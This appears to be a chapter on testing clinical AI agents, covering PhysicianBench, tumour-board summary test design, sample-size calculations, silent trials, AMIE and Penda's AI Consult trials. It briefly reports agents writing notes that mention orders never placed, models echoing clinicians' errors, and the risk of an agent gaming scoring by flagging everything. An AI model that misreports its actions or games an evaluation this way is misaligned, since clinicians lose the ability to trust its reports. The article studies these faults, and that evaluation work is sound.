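An agent that fails half its tasks may still be useful, because a single failed checkpoint fails a whole PhysicianBench task. In Tang and Wang's rerun, GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the subtasks but passed only 38% of the tasks. If the usual fault is a missing monitoring instruction, a reviewing doctor could add it in a few seconds, and the draft might still save time. The run with the adrenal patient was much worse than most.

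This works better when the doctor can see the fault. An endocrinologist would probably notice an unexpected prescription for fludrocortisone. A fact the agent left out is much harder to notice, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. To find it, the doctor would have to search the chart, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Omissions are also the most common fault in both PhysicianBench and the retrieval benchmark.

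When a note mentions an order that was never placed, the error is just as hard to notice by reading the note. But this fault should be easier to prevent, because software could compare the actions in the note with the orders in the record and show the doctor any that don't match. The benchmark's graders already check the record for the expected orders.

### Tidied records

PhysicianBench is much closer to clinical work than a written case is, but its tasks are selected too. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues started with 185 consultations and kept only those that required at least two steps of reasoning and several sources of data, so the tasks are probably harder than the average request to a specialist.

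The records are easier to use than many real ones. They contain no images, so an agent never has to open a fax like the one in Ruth's chart. The team also mapped laboratory results and vital signs to standard codes, which would make Ruth's two creatinine results easy to match. Each server starts with only one patient's record, so an agent can't easily place an order for the wrong person.

To protect privacy, the team shifted dates, slightly changed laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and drugs, and inserted irrelevant ones. A language model rewrote the notes. The paper calls the resulting records real and the website calls them synthetic, but "heavily altered copies of real records" would be more accurate. Physicians checked that the altered records still supported the answers, but the rewriting may have made the notes clearer or removed some of the copied text that clutters real notes.

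The requests are also unusually clear. A busy doctor might ask only "and her potassium?" and expect the agent to know which patient and which result. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, test how models handle this in 324 conversations in which the doctor's requests become less explicit and the agent may have to question a simulated patient. On their strictest measure, one weak reply out of four fails the whole conversation. They conclude that leading models are not yet reliable assistants.

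Finally, PhysicianBench gives the agent a set of functions to call. If a hospital's system doesn't let outside software place orders through such functions, the agent would have to use the same screens as the staff. *MedUIGym* (2026) presents a simulated record system for testing this, in which agents read screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. Skill with one kind of interface may not carry over to the other. Tang and Wang also tested their eight models on administrative tasks in an on-screen portal. Without the added software, Claude Sonnet 5 came first on these tasks with 34.1%, although it tied for fifth on PhysicianBench.

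## Designing a test on patient records

PhysicianBench and similar tests compare models on tasks that researchers selected and records that they tidied. A hospital has a narrower need, which is to know whether a particular agent is good enough at one job with its own patients. It can learn a lot about this without affecting anyone's care by running a retrospective test, in which the agent works on past patients' records as they stood at the time and doctors check the results.

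One example is an agent that drafts the patient summaries for a hospital's lung tumour board. According to *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, preparing a summary by hand takes from five minutes to more than an hour.

### State the claim

Before it sees any results, the team running the test should write down which patients the agent will handle, what it may do and how many mistakes are too many. Without these details, no test can show that the agent is "ready for tumour boards".

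| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Every adult on the lung tumour board's list at three named hospitals |
| Task | Draft a one-page summary from the record as it stood the day before the meeting, with a source for each fact |
| Permitted actions | Search and read the record, and flag missing information; no orders, no entries, no treatment advice |
| User | The oncologist who presents the patient and checks the draft |
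| Comparator | A summary that hospital staff write from the same record |
| Unacceptable error rate | Critical errors in more than 10% of summaries, or severe ones in more than 1% |

A critical error here is an omission or misstatement of a fact that the board needs for its decision. It is severe if it could seriously harm the patient. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting at which someone proposed a second course of radiation to the area where a patient's prostate had been. The board dropped the idea when the radiation oncologist pointed out that the patient had already received 71.8 gray there. A summary that left out the earlier dose would contain a severe error, even if every sentence in it were true.

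The claim also needs a clear definition of success, because a loose one can make the same agent look much better. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small model matched the board for 16 of 17 patients (94%) on whether to aim for a cure, but for only six (35%) on the first-choice treatment.

A claim that leaves out treatment advice is easier to support. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, clinicians rated the models' case summaries 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5 on average, but rated the models' treatment recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6.

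If someone has already published a test of a similar agent, the hospital has to judge whether the result applies to its own plans. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for this, the BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers answer a fixed set of factual questions about how they built it. A hospital then records in an added column whether each answer holds where it wants to use the model. The card for the twenty-case oncology study, checked against the tumour-board agent, might look like this.

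| Question on the card | Twenty-case oncology study | Does it hold for the tumour-board agent? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Answering a doctor's questions about treatment | No, the agent only prepares the case |
| Who created the examples? | The researchers, who invented the patients | No, staff write real records for other purposes |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | No, letters and results may be missing |
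| Is there one exchange or several? | One request per patient | Partly, since the oncologist may ask follow-up questions |
| Does the test treat the output as the final decision? | Yes, graders marked the answer itself | No, an oncologist edits the draft and the board decides |
| What does the test measure? | The share of statements that are correct | No, the board needs every critical fact about each patient |

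Raman and colleagues divide such assumptions into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can check them with samples from the hospital. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the outputs, such as whether the oncologist notices a mistake in the draft, and no retrospective test can check them, however good its cases are.

Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial to show that both kinds matter. In that trial, language models identified the right condition 95% of the time from complete written cases, but members of the public who used the models did so only 34% of the time. They attribute 12 percentage points of the gap to patients' own wording, 19 to the switch from a single prompt to a conversation, and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions. The split is rough, because the 30 points are what was left over and the first two figures depend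 on the order of the calculation. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the cards, but filling one in takes about an hour and would have stopped anyone from applying the oncology study's 91% to this agent.

### Take patients as they come

The simplest fair sample is every patient on the board's list from a chosen date until the team has enough. A random draw from a longer period also works. Both are fair only if nobody chooses patients after looking at their records.

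Existing collections of real tumour-board cases mostly fall short of this. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* draws on five of them. One included only patients whose notes gave an explicit recommendation and the meeting date. Another excluded patients without suitable earlier notes, and a third limited its final sample to people with melanoma. There were practical reasons for all of these rules, but together they favour well-documented patients.

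Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, tested a Microsoft agent that does almost the same job as the one in the example. Its summaries included, at least in part, 94% of the most important facts about 71 patients. The test included only patients with complete exports of imaging, biomarkers, diagnoses, medicines, procedures and social history. The team also scored only facts that appeared somewhere in the data, because removing identifying details had taken out some documents. This was fair to the agent, which could not have found the missing facts, but a doctor who knew about a scan at another hospital would have mentioned it. The 94% therefore measures how well the agent summarises what is in the record, and the board may also need facts that are not there.

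Patients with missing data have to stay in the test because an agent can fail badly on them. In one case in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, the board had recommended an endoscopy with a biopsy, but Google's Gemma model, given a single old report, produced a plan for advanced prostate cancer. It should have said that the record contained too little information.

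Sometimes the team can't avoid excluding patients, for example those who have refused to let researchers use their records. It should then report how many it excluded and why, and calculate how much the exclusions could change the score. Suppose the list has 330 patients, the team excludes 30 because their scanned documents are unreadable, and the agent writes an acceptable summary for 285 of the other 300, a score of 95%. If the agent would have failed on all 30 excluded patients, its score on the full list would be 86%.

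The agent must also see each record as it stood before the meeting. Notes written afterwards often contain the board's decision, and entries that appear to be earlier can also reveal it. For the cases from University Hospital Essen, the researchers kept only notes dated before the board's report. They also removed entries from the patient's history that had the same date as the report and looked like recommendations. A careful team would select entries by when they became visible to staff, since doctors sometimes finish a note days after the visit it describes.

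Testing at several hospitals is better than testing at one because hospitals keep records differently and want different summaries. Stanford's thoracic board limits each summary to 999 characters, while other boards expect much longer ones. An agent tuned to one format could do badly with the other, even if it found the same facts.

Public recordings are an easier source of cases, but hospitals choose which meetings to post. Li and colleagues collected 611 cases from 219 tumour-board meetings on YouTube, a far larger set than most. The best model scored only 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the boards' conclusions. It received a case summary and the presenter's slides, so someone had already prepared the case, and the score is little evidence of how well the model could do that itself.

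### Keep the test cases unseen

Private hospital records are less likely than published cases to be in a model's training data, but the safest choice is still patients whose meetings took place after the model's training ended. The conclusions in *OpenTumorBoard* come from public videos. Li and colleagues removed clues to each conclusion from the case materials, but a model trained on transcripts of the videos could still have seen the answers.

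A hospital's own records can also be a problem for testing if the hospital develops models with them. Stanford uses its research archive to build AI tools, so Cahoon and colleagues, whose test of searching long records was described earlier, took their Stanford patients from a part of the archive set aside for testing.

Contamination during development is probably a bigger risk for the tumour-board agent. Blondeel and colleagues raised the agent's recall of the most important facts from 0.66 to 0.84 by using a more specialised prompt, which they describe as the most effective change they made while refining the agent. If they refined it on the same 71 patients they tested it on, some of that gain may not carry over to new patients.

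The hospital can prevent this by giving the developers a separate set of patients to practise on. The developers then fix the model version, prompt, tools and settings, and somebody outside their team runs the agent on the sealed cases. The developers receive the overall result but no individual cases until the test is over. If they change the agent afterwards, they need new patients to show that the change helped.

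New patients require new answer keys, and a "living" benchmark can help provide them. In September 2026, Cahoon and colleagues described one that physicians check once and a program then refreshes. A language model first extracts facts from all the notes written before a patient's hospital admission and removes duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives those facts and the doctor's admission note. It writes questions using the note, which shows what mattered to the doctor that day. The answers may use only the earlier facts, so an agent can't find them in the admission note.

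Fifteen physicians then checked 675 questions, with two reviewing each one. They judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart, but thought only 73.3% of the questions sounded like something a doctor would ask. The final set contains 508 of the questions.

The team tested whether the program could work without them by running it on admissions from 2026, two years later than the originals, and keeping all 1,000 questions it produced. Qwen 3.5 27B, a mid-sized model, found 73% of the expected facts in the original set and 70% in the new one, so the new questions were about as hard.

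The new questions could be worse than the old ones even if they are similarly difficult. If the program did as well as before, about 160 of the 1,000 would be clinically irrelevant, and nobody has removed them. The method has also worked at only one institution, on adults with at least 100 notes each, and it doesn't weigh facts by importance. For the tumour board, a hospital could use the method to draft the list of facts that each summary should contain, and have physicians check a random sample of every batch, not only the first.

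### How many patients

The number of patients depends on the claim, and the team can calculate it before the test starts. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For an expected success rate of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients. The head and neck study used far fewer, so the interval around its 94% runs from 71% to 100%.

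To show that the agent meets a limit, the hospital needs the whole interval to lie within that limit, however narrow the interval is. If at most 10% of summaries may contain a critical error, the interval for the share without one must lie entirely above 90%. With 300 patients, the agent would need at least 281 acceptable summaries (93.7%). An agent whose true rate of acceptable summaries is exactly 90% would usually fail this test.

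Comparing the agent with staff takes more patients. Suppose the agent succeeds for 90% of patients (p₁) and staff succeed for 80% (p₂). If each works on a different group, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 85%. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The answer is 199 patients per group, or 398 in all.

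In a retrospective test, the agent and the staff can both work on every patient, which is more efficient. Only patients for whom one succeeds and the other fails help to compare them. The test needs about 108 patients if this happens with 14% of them, and about 202 if it happens with 26%, the rate expected if the agent's failures are unrelated to the staff's.

Severe errors usually determine the size. By the rule of three, putting their rate below 1% takes about 300 patients without one. The exact number is

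n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 patients.

If the agent makes even one severe error among the 299 patients, the test fails to show that the rate is below 1%. A test that allows one severe error needs 473 patients. Even a fairly safe agent can fail the smaller test by chance. An agent with a true rate of one severe error in 200 patients has only a 22% chance of passing, and the chance rises to 74% if the rate is one in 1,000. A hospital that expects a rate only a little below its limit should therefore plan for many more than 299 patients.

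These numbers apply to the sample as a whole. If the hospital wants a margin of five points for each of four kinds of lung cancer, it needs 139 patients of each kind, or 556 in total. If one kind makes up a tenth of the list, the hospital would need about 1,390 consecutive patients to get 139 with that kind. It could instead randomly select extra patients with the rare kind, report their results separately, and use the case-mix formula to calculate the overall rate.

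Small subgroups can produce striking results that are hard to interpret. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the model's advice fully matched the guidelines for all ten patients with stage I cancer but only five of the ten with stage II. The exact 95% confidence interval for the stage II rate runs from 19% to 81%.

The number of hospitals matters if the claim is meant to apply to other hospitals. The same software and habits affect all patients at a hospital, so their results tend to be similar. Even if the correlation within hospitals is only 0.02, 100 patients from each of three hospitals provide about as much information about hospitals in general as 101 independent patients. Ten patients from each of 30 hospitals would provide as much as about 254. The example claim therefore names its three hospitals.

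### Decide what counts as correct

The board's own decision is already in the record, but it is an imperfect answer key because a good summary can lead to a decision that another board would not have made. Agreement with the board is also less informative when most of its decisions are the same. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, models agreed with a board on roughly 60% to 70% of patients. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients (72%), so if agreement meant naming the same broad treatment, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have done at least as well.

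A single specialist is a poor substitute for the board. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations* compared surgeons' plans for 216 patients with a board's decisions at the same stage. The board replaced the plan entirely for 25.0% of the patients and added to it for another 38.4%.

For the tumour-board agent, the reference standard should instead be a list of the facts that each summary must contain. Two physicians work separately, without seeing the agent's draft, to list the facts and mark the critical ones, and a third settles their disagreements, as Yao and colleagues recommend.

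Mehandru and colleagues used the same arrangement for *ER-Reason*. The first two physicians agreed exactly only 52.6% of the time, but their final rankings of the possible diagnoses were much closer, with a correlation of 0.766. A study should therefore report both exact agreement and a looser measure that separates small differences from serious ones.

Some agreement also happens by chance, so researchers correct for it with Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, pairs of oncologists disagreed about chemotherapy for an average of 27% of patients with early breast cancer, a kappa of 0.47. After they saw the result of a genetic test of the tumour, they disagreed about 7%, and kappa rose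 to 0.85. Much of the disagreement had come from missing information, so the answer key should record which facts were unavailable.

Physicians reviewing tumour-board summaries seem to agree more on what the record contains than on which facts matter. In Blondeel and colleagues' study, reviewers agreed almost perfectly (0.976) on whether the record supported a statement, but less (0.66) on whether a fact was of high, medium or low importance. A test that counts critical errors depends on judgements of importance, so its reviewers should have a written definition of "critical", with examples, and practise on records from patients who are not in the test.

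The third physician should also check some of the facts everyone agrees on. *An agentic AI workflow for automated high fidelity curation of cancer diagnosis*, a study by the data company Tempus, compared an AI system with human abstractors on 1,497 cancer patients. After reviewers rechecked the disagreements and corrected mistakes in the human labels, the system's F1 score for tumour type rose from 0.91 to 0.96. Even if all the corrections were right, a review limited to disagreements can't find cases where the system and the human made the same mistake, so it tends to favour the system.

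Language models aren't yet reliable enough to do all the marking, though this would save a lot of time. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, a GPT model used as a judge picked the same best system as the clinicians in only 7 of 12 comparisons. A program that checked whether the record supported each statement was worse. It gave Gemma's treatment recommendations 0.609 out of 1, although they scored 0.166 when compared with what the boards had recommended. Most of the statements were true but not relevant. A model could do a first pass on the tumour-board summaries, as long as physicians mark every possible critical error and a random sample of the rest.

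The main result should be the share of patients whose summary has no critical error, with severe errors counted separately. An average over facts, like the oncology study's 91%, can't show how many patients had errors in their summaries.

The test should also give the agent credit for reporting that it can't find something, as in the chart audits by Chatrath and colleagues. But an agent could exploit this by flagging everything, so the test should penalize unnecessary flags too. Yao and colleagues propose that a clinical group set the penalties for missed and unnecessary warnings before the test.

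Suppose 20 of 200 patients have a gap in their records that the agent should flag. Agent A flags 18 of them and raises 40 unnecessary flags. Agent B flags 12 and raises 5 unnecessary flags. If a missed gap counts as much as ten unnecessary flags, A's error score is 60 and B's is 85, so A is better. If a missed gap counts as much as three, the scores are 46 and 29, so B is better. Anyone who set this weight after seeing the results could choose the winner.

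Each patient should go through the agent at least three times. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* found fully consistent advice for only 90 of 242 gynaecological cancer patients (37.2%) when the researchers repeated the cases. The team should report both pass@1 (the chance that a single run is right) and pass^3 (the chance that three runs are all right). The gastrointestinal cancer study took a majority vote over three runs instead. If each run is right 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but a hospital that runs the agent once per patient will get the right answer only 80% of the time.

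Physicians compared with the agent should get the same records, the same cut-off date and a realistic amount of time, and they should not already know the patients. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* found that oncology fellows at the Mayo Clinic spent about 14 minutes less per patient reviewing the agent's summary than writing their own, but the fellows may have been familiar with some of the cases, which could have affected the difference. The study is based on 57 survey responses from five physicians, and it states that the results do not establish safety or readiness for routine use.

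### Report the whole test

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Several of them would have answered questions raised earlier about published studies. Researchers should report the model's version and last training date, the dates of the oldest and newest test data, and the data they used to develop their prompts. They should also report how patients moved through the study, why they left any data out, and how closely the assessors agreed. The checklist also includes the intended user and the amount of human oversight, which are already in the claim.

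The checklist asks for a study protocol and registration only when researchers evaluate a model as part of clinical work, so a retrospective test could meet every applicable item without either. The tumour-board team should register its protocol anyway, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it chose the 10% limit or the definition of a critical error after seeing the results.

Gallifant and colleagues intend to keep updating TRIPOD-LLM, so researchers should check for the current version. In February, a separate international group published *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), a newer alternative that does not replace TRIPOD-LLM. A study can follow either one fully and still have a biased sample, but readers will be able to see the bias.

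### Privacy, cost and outdated models

Privacy is a good reason not to publish patient records, but hospitals can test an agent where the records are kept. The Mayo Clinic ran Microsoft's agent in an environment it controlled, and hospitals can run Blondeel and colleagues' scoring program locally without sharing any patient text. The head and neck study used models small enough to run on local computers. Running models locally may limit the choice, and in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* the commercial GPT and Gemini models did better than the others where hospitals could use them. The hospital should test the version it will be able to run. Outsiders still can't check the records, which is a real loss, but the team can publish its protocol, scoring rules and results for each kind of patient.

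If two physicians each spend half an hour on each of 300 records, the review takes 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Adjudication and marking add more. Raman and colleagues respond to concerns about this workload by saying that checking task assumptions needs only a few samples from the hospital. A few samples are enough to find large problems. Twenty real records might well show that the agent can't read scanned letters, and a sensible team would start there. But showing that severe errors are rarer than 1% requires hundreds of patients, whatever the design. Hospitals could share the work by using a common protocol and each contributing some of their patients.

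The third objection is that models change faster than studies appear. Mehandru and colleagues note that one of the models in Brodeur's study was out of date by the time of publication. This matters less for a retrospective test, because most of the work goes into the records and answer keys. Once those exist, the hospital can run a new model in days, although physicians still have to mark its summaries. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools, since the earlier result applies only to the earlier version. Reusing a sealed test gradually lets developers tune their systems to it, so each round should include some new patients.

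### What small sets of vignettes are good for

A few dozen vignettes are still the best place to start. Developers can use them to find out within an hour whether an agent crashes, ignores its instructions or puts facts in the wrong fields. *Evaluation of Oncotimia* (2026) used invented lung cancer patients for a technical test of a program that fills in tumour-board forms, a reasonable first step before the program gets access to real records. Developers can also rerun the same vignettes after every change to check that nothing has broken. Because the patients don't exist, anyone can publish the cases and let others find mistakes in them.

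Vignettes are also useful for dangerous situations too rare to turn up reliably in a sample. Suppose one patient in 500 has a pathology report that belongs to somebody else with the same name. A test on 299 consecutive patients has a 55% chance of including none of these patients, but a doctor could write ten such cases in an afternoon.

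## Testing agents with clinicians and patients

Even if the tumour-board agent does well on past records, patients may be no better off, because the oncologist may ignore its draft or trust it when it is wrong. A hospital can only find this out by testing the agent with its own staff.

### What staff do with the advice

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Since 2024, a tool called AI Consult has used a language model to check what the officers write in the patient record and suggest corrections.

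*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 of these records from 2024. The tool's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. In 115 visits (7.8%) the advice was actively harmful, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the most common fault was an unsuitable medicine, though follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. Because the 99% and the 7.8% add up to more than 100%, the reviewers must have judged the advice both consistent with the guidelines and harmful in at least 101 visits.

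Penda's own audit of the same early version found nothing unsafe. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases, one of which had too little documentation to judge. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm.

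Clinicians also influence the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models at various settings on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to list it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. When the opinion included the correct diagnosis, they became 20.4 points more likely to list it, partly because they repeated the opinion. An agent may therefore be least reliable when the doctor is mistaken, which is when a second opinion matters most. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy.

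An agent that writes notes changes the record it will later read. If its summary repeats the false statement that Ruth Hallam has no kidney disease, the next doctor may copy it, and the agent will then find the error in more places.

Researchers can study these effects in stages, each of which exposes patients to more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
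|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | The agent runs on live records, but staff don't see its output | Whether it works on current, unfinished records | How staff would respond |
| Supervised use | People use it while somebody watches, with rules for stopping | Whether they can use it, and common dangers | Whether care is better than without it |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides who gets the agent | Whether it changes care or health | Very rare harms, or the effects of later versions |
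| Monitoring after release | Staff use it routinely and a team checks samples | Rare harms, falling use and changes after updates | What caused a change, unless some staff work without it |

### Silent mode

A silent trial runs a system on patients' live data while hiding its output from the staff treating them. It is a way to find technical faults that takes few resources. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that this stage has had less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical studies. Silent trials have to happen locally because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, as one of the researchers says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

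Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) ran a sepsis alarm in silent mode in two San Diego emergency departments (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, a conventional neural network scores each patient's risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model looks for symptoms in the notes, and a calculator uses them to rank 19 possible conditions. The system then alerts the nurse if severe sepsis is in the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection. The system reads live records through FHIR as an agent would, but it is not an agent because its steps are fixed.

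Over six weeks in 2024, the system processed 754 visits. It detected 70.8% of the patients with sepsis, and 58.2% of its alerts were correct. The figures on past records had been 72.1% and 52.9%. The close match is encouraging because the live system sometimes worked from unfinished notes. The neural network alone caught as many septic patients, but only 25.1% of its alerts were correct.

Both results are probably too favourable. The study included only patients whose risk score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so septic patients with lower scores did not count as missed. The scoring rules were also uneven. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis came first. So the study presumably left out some false alarms that nurses would have received. The same rules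 applied to the past records, so the comparison between the two tests is still fair.

Nobody saw the alerts, so the study can't show whether nurses would have acted on them. Silent mode is also limited for testing agents because their later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent orders a repeat potassium test for Ruth in silent mode, nobody takes the blood, and the team never learns what the agent would have done with the result. The team also has to decide beforehand who will step in if the hidden output reveals a danger that staff have missed.

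### Supervised use

AMIE is a Google chat system that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. Peter Brodeur, who led the emergency-department chart study, helped lead a test of AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). In the test, 100 patients completed a text chat with AMIE in the five days before an urgent-care appointment, and their doctors then received the transcript and a summary.

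A physician watched every chat over a video call and was to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, the chat seriously distressed the patient, the physician saw a potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked. No chat met these conditions. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of such chats of up to 3%. The physician also spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes, such as AMIE's error of treating a past operation as upcoming. The safety result therefore applies to AMIE with a doctor present.

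Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, a panel established the final diagnosis from the chart eight weeks later. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities for 88 patients (90%) and was first on the list for 55 (56%).

But AMIE may have influenced the answer key. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the key relied on clinical judgement, usually that of a doctor who had been sent AMIE's suggestions before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys the doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the material. In 57% of the other 44, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

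Evaluators who did not know which diagnoses and treatment plans came from AMIE and which came from physicians found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, point out that AMIE could neither examine patients nor read their records. The physicians could do both, and most of those who answered the survey had also read AMIE's suggestions, so the evaluators were not comparing independent opinions.

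The 100 patients were a narrow group. The clinic accepted only adults with a single complaint that triage staff had judged not to be an emergency. They had to be existing patients who used the online portal, had English listed as their main language and could use a device other than a mobile phone. The study excluded people who were known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and the participants accounted for about 7% of them. More than half of those visits were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50. Ruth might have qualified, since tiredness is a single complaint, but AMIE would have learned about her spironolactone only if she had mentioned it.

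The study had no control group, so Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that it can't measure AMIE's benefit over ordinary care. The team also changed the underlying model halfway through, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because replies had become slow. The overall figures combine both versions and don't show any difference between them.

Supervised studies can also show whether people keep using a system, which tests on past records cannot. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department. The system fitted safely into the department's work, but staff used it less and less over four weeks.

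### Randomised comparisons

The first randomised trials of GPT-4 with doctors used written cases. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors who could use it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own did better than either group. NEJM Clinician reports that in a later trial with 92 clinicians and five vignettes, those who had GPT-4 outperformed those who didn't. The two trials are now mainly of historical interest, but the first was early evidence that a good model doesn't automatically improve its users' performance.

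Members of the public may benefit even less. In Bean and colleagues' (2026) trial, which Raman and colleagues reanalysed, people who used the models were no better than a control group at working out what was wrong or where to seek help. Lopez and colleagues cite this result as a reason to test models in use as well as on their own.

In early 2025, Penda tested a new version of AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, with real patients in 15 of its clinics. It randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. The tool checks the record whenever a clinician finishes a section and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red alert before continuing but can overrule it. For the other clinicians, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the team knew which ones they would have received.

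The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. Korom and colleagues found fewer errors of every kind among clinicians with the tool.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
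| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as those in the silent group would have. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and this campaign.

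The raters also saw only the notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more will improve the notes even if the care stays the same, which may be partly why history-taking improved most. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients had follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

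A second trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

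After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible. The raw result does not favour the tool, probably because the two groups had different mixes of patients. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If its patients were more likely to need further treatment, they would have raised the AI group's raw failure rate.

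The notes improved again, with better diagnoses and treatment plans, which makes the result hard to interpret. Better notes may not improve patients' health much, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large effect to expect when treatment fails in only 2% of patients.

Clinicians' responses to the alerts may also have limited the benefit. An expert panel judged 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

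An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers linked none to the tool. But the panel rated 4.2% of the red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google was planning its own randomised trial. It would compare conversational AI with standard practice among consenting patients of Included Health, a US provider of online care. The trial still needed ethics approval then, and there seem to be no published results yet.

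*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* calls for tumour board trials that test whether AI improves doctors' decisions or saves them time, instead of more studies of whether it agrees with them. A hospital could randomly assign each patient a summary drafted by the agent or one written by staff. Reviewers who don't know which kind each patient had could then count the decisions that the board had to change because of a missing fact.

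### Monitoring after release

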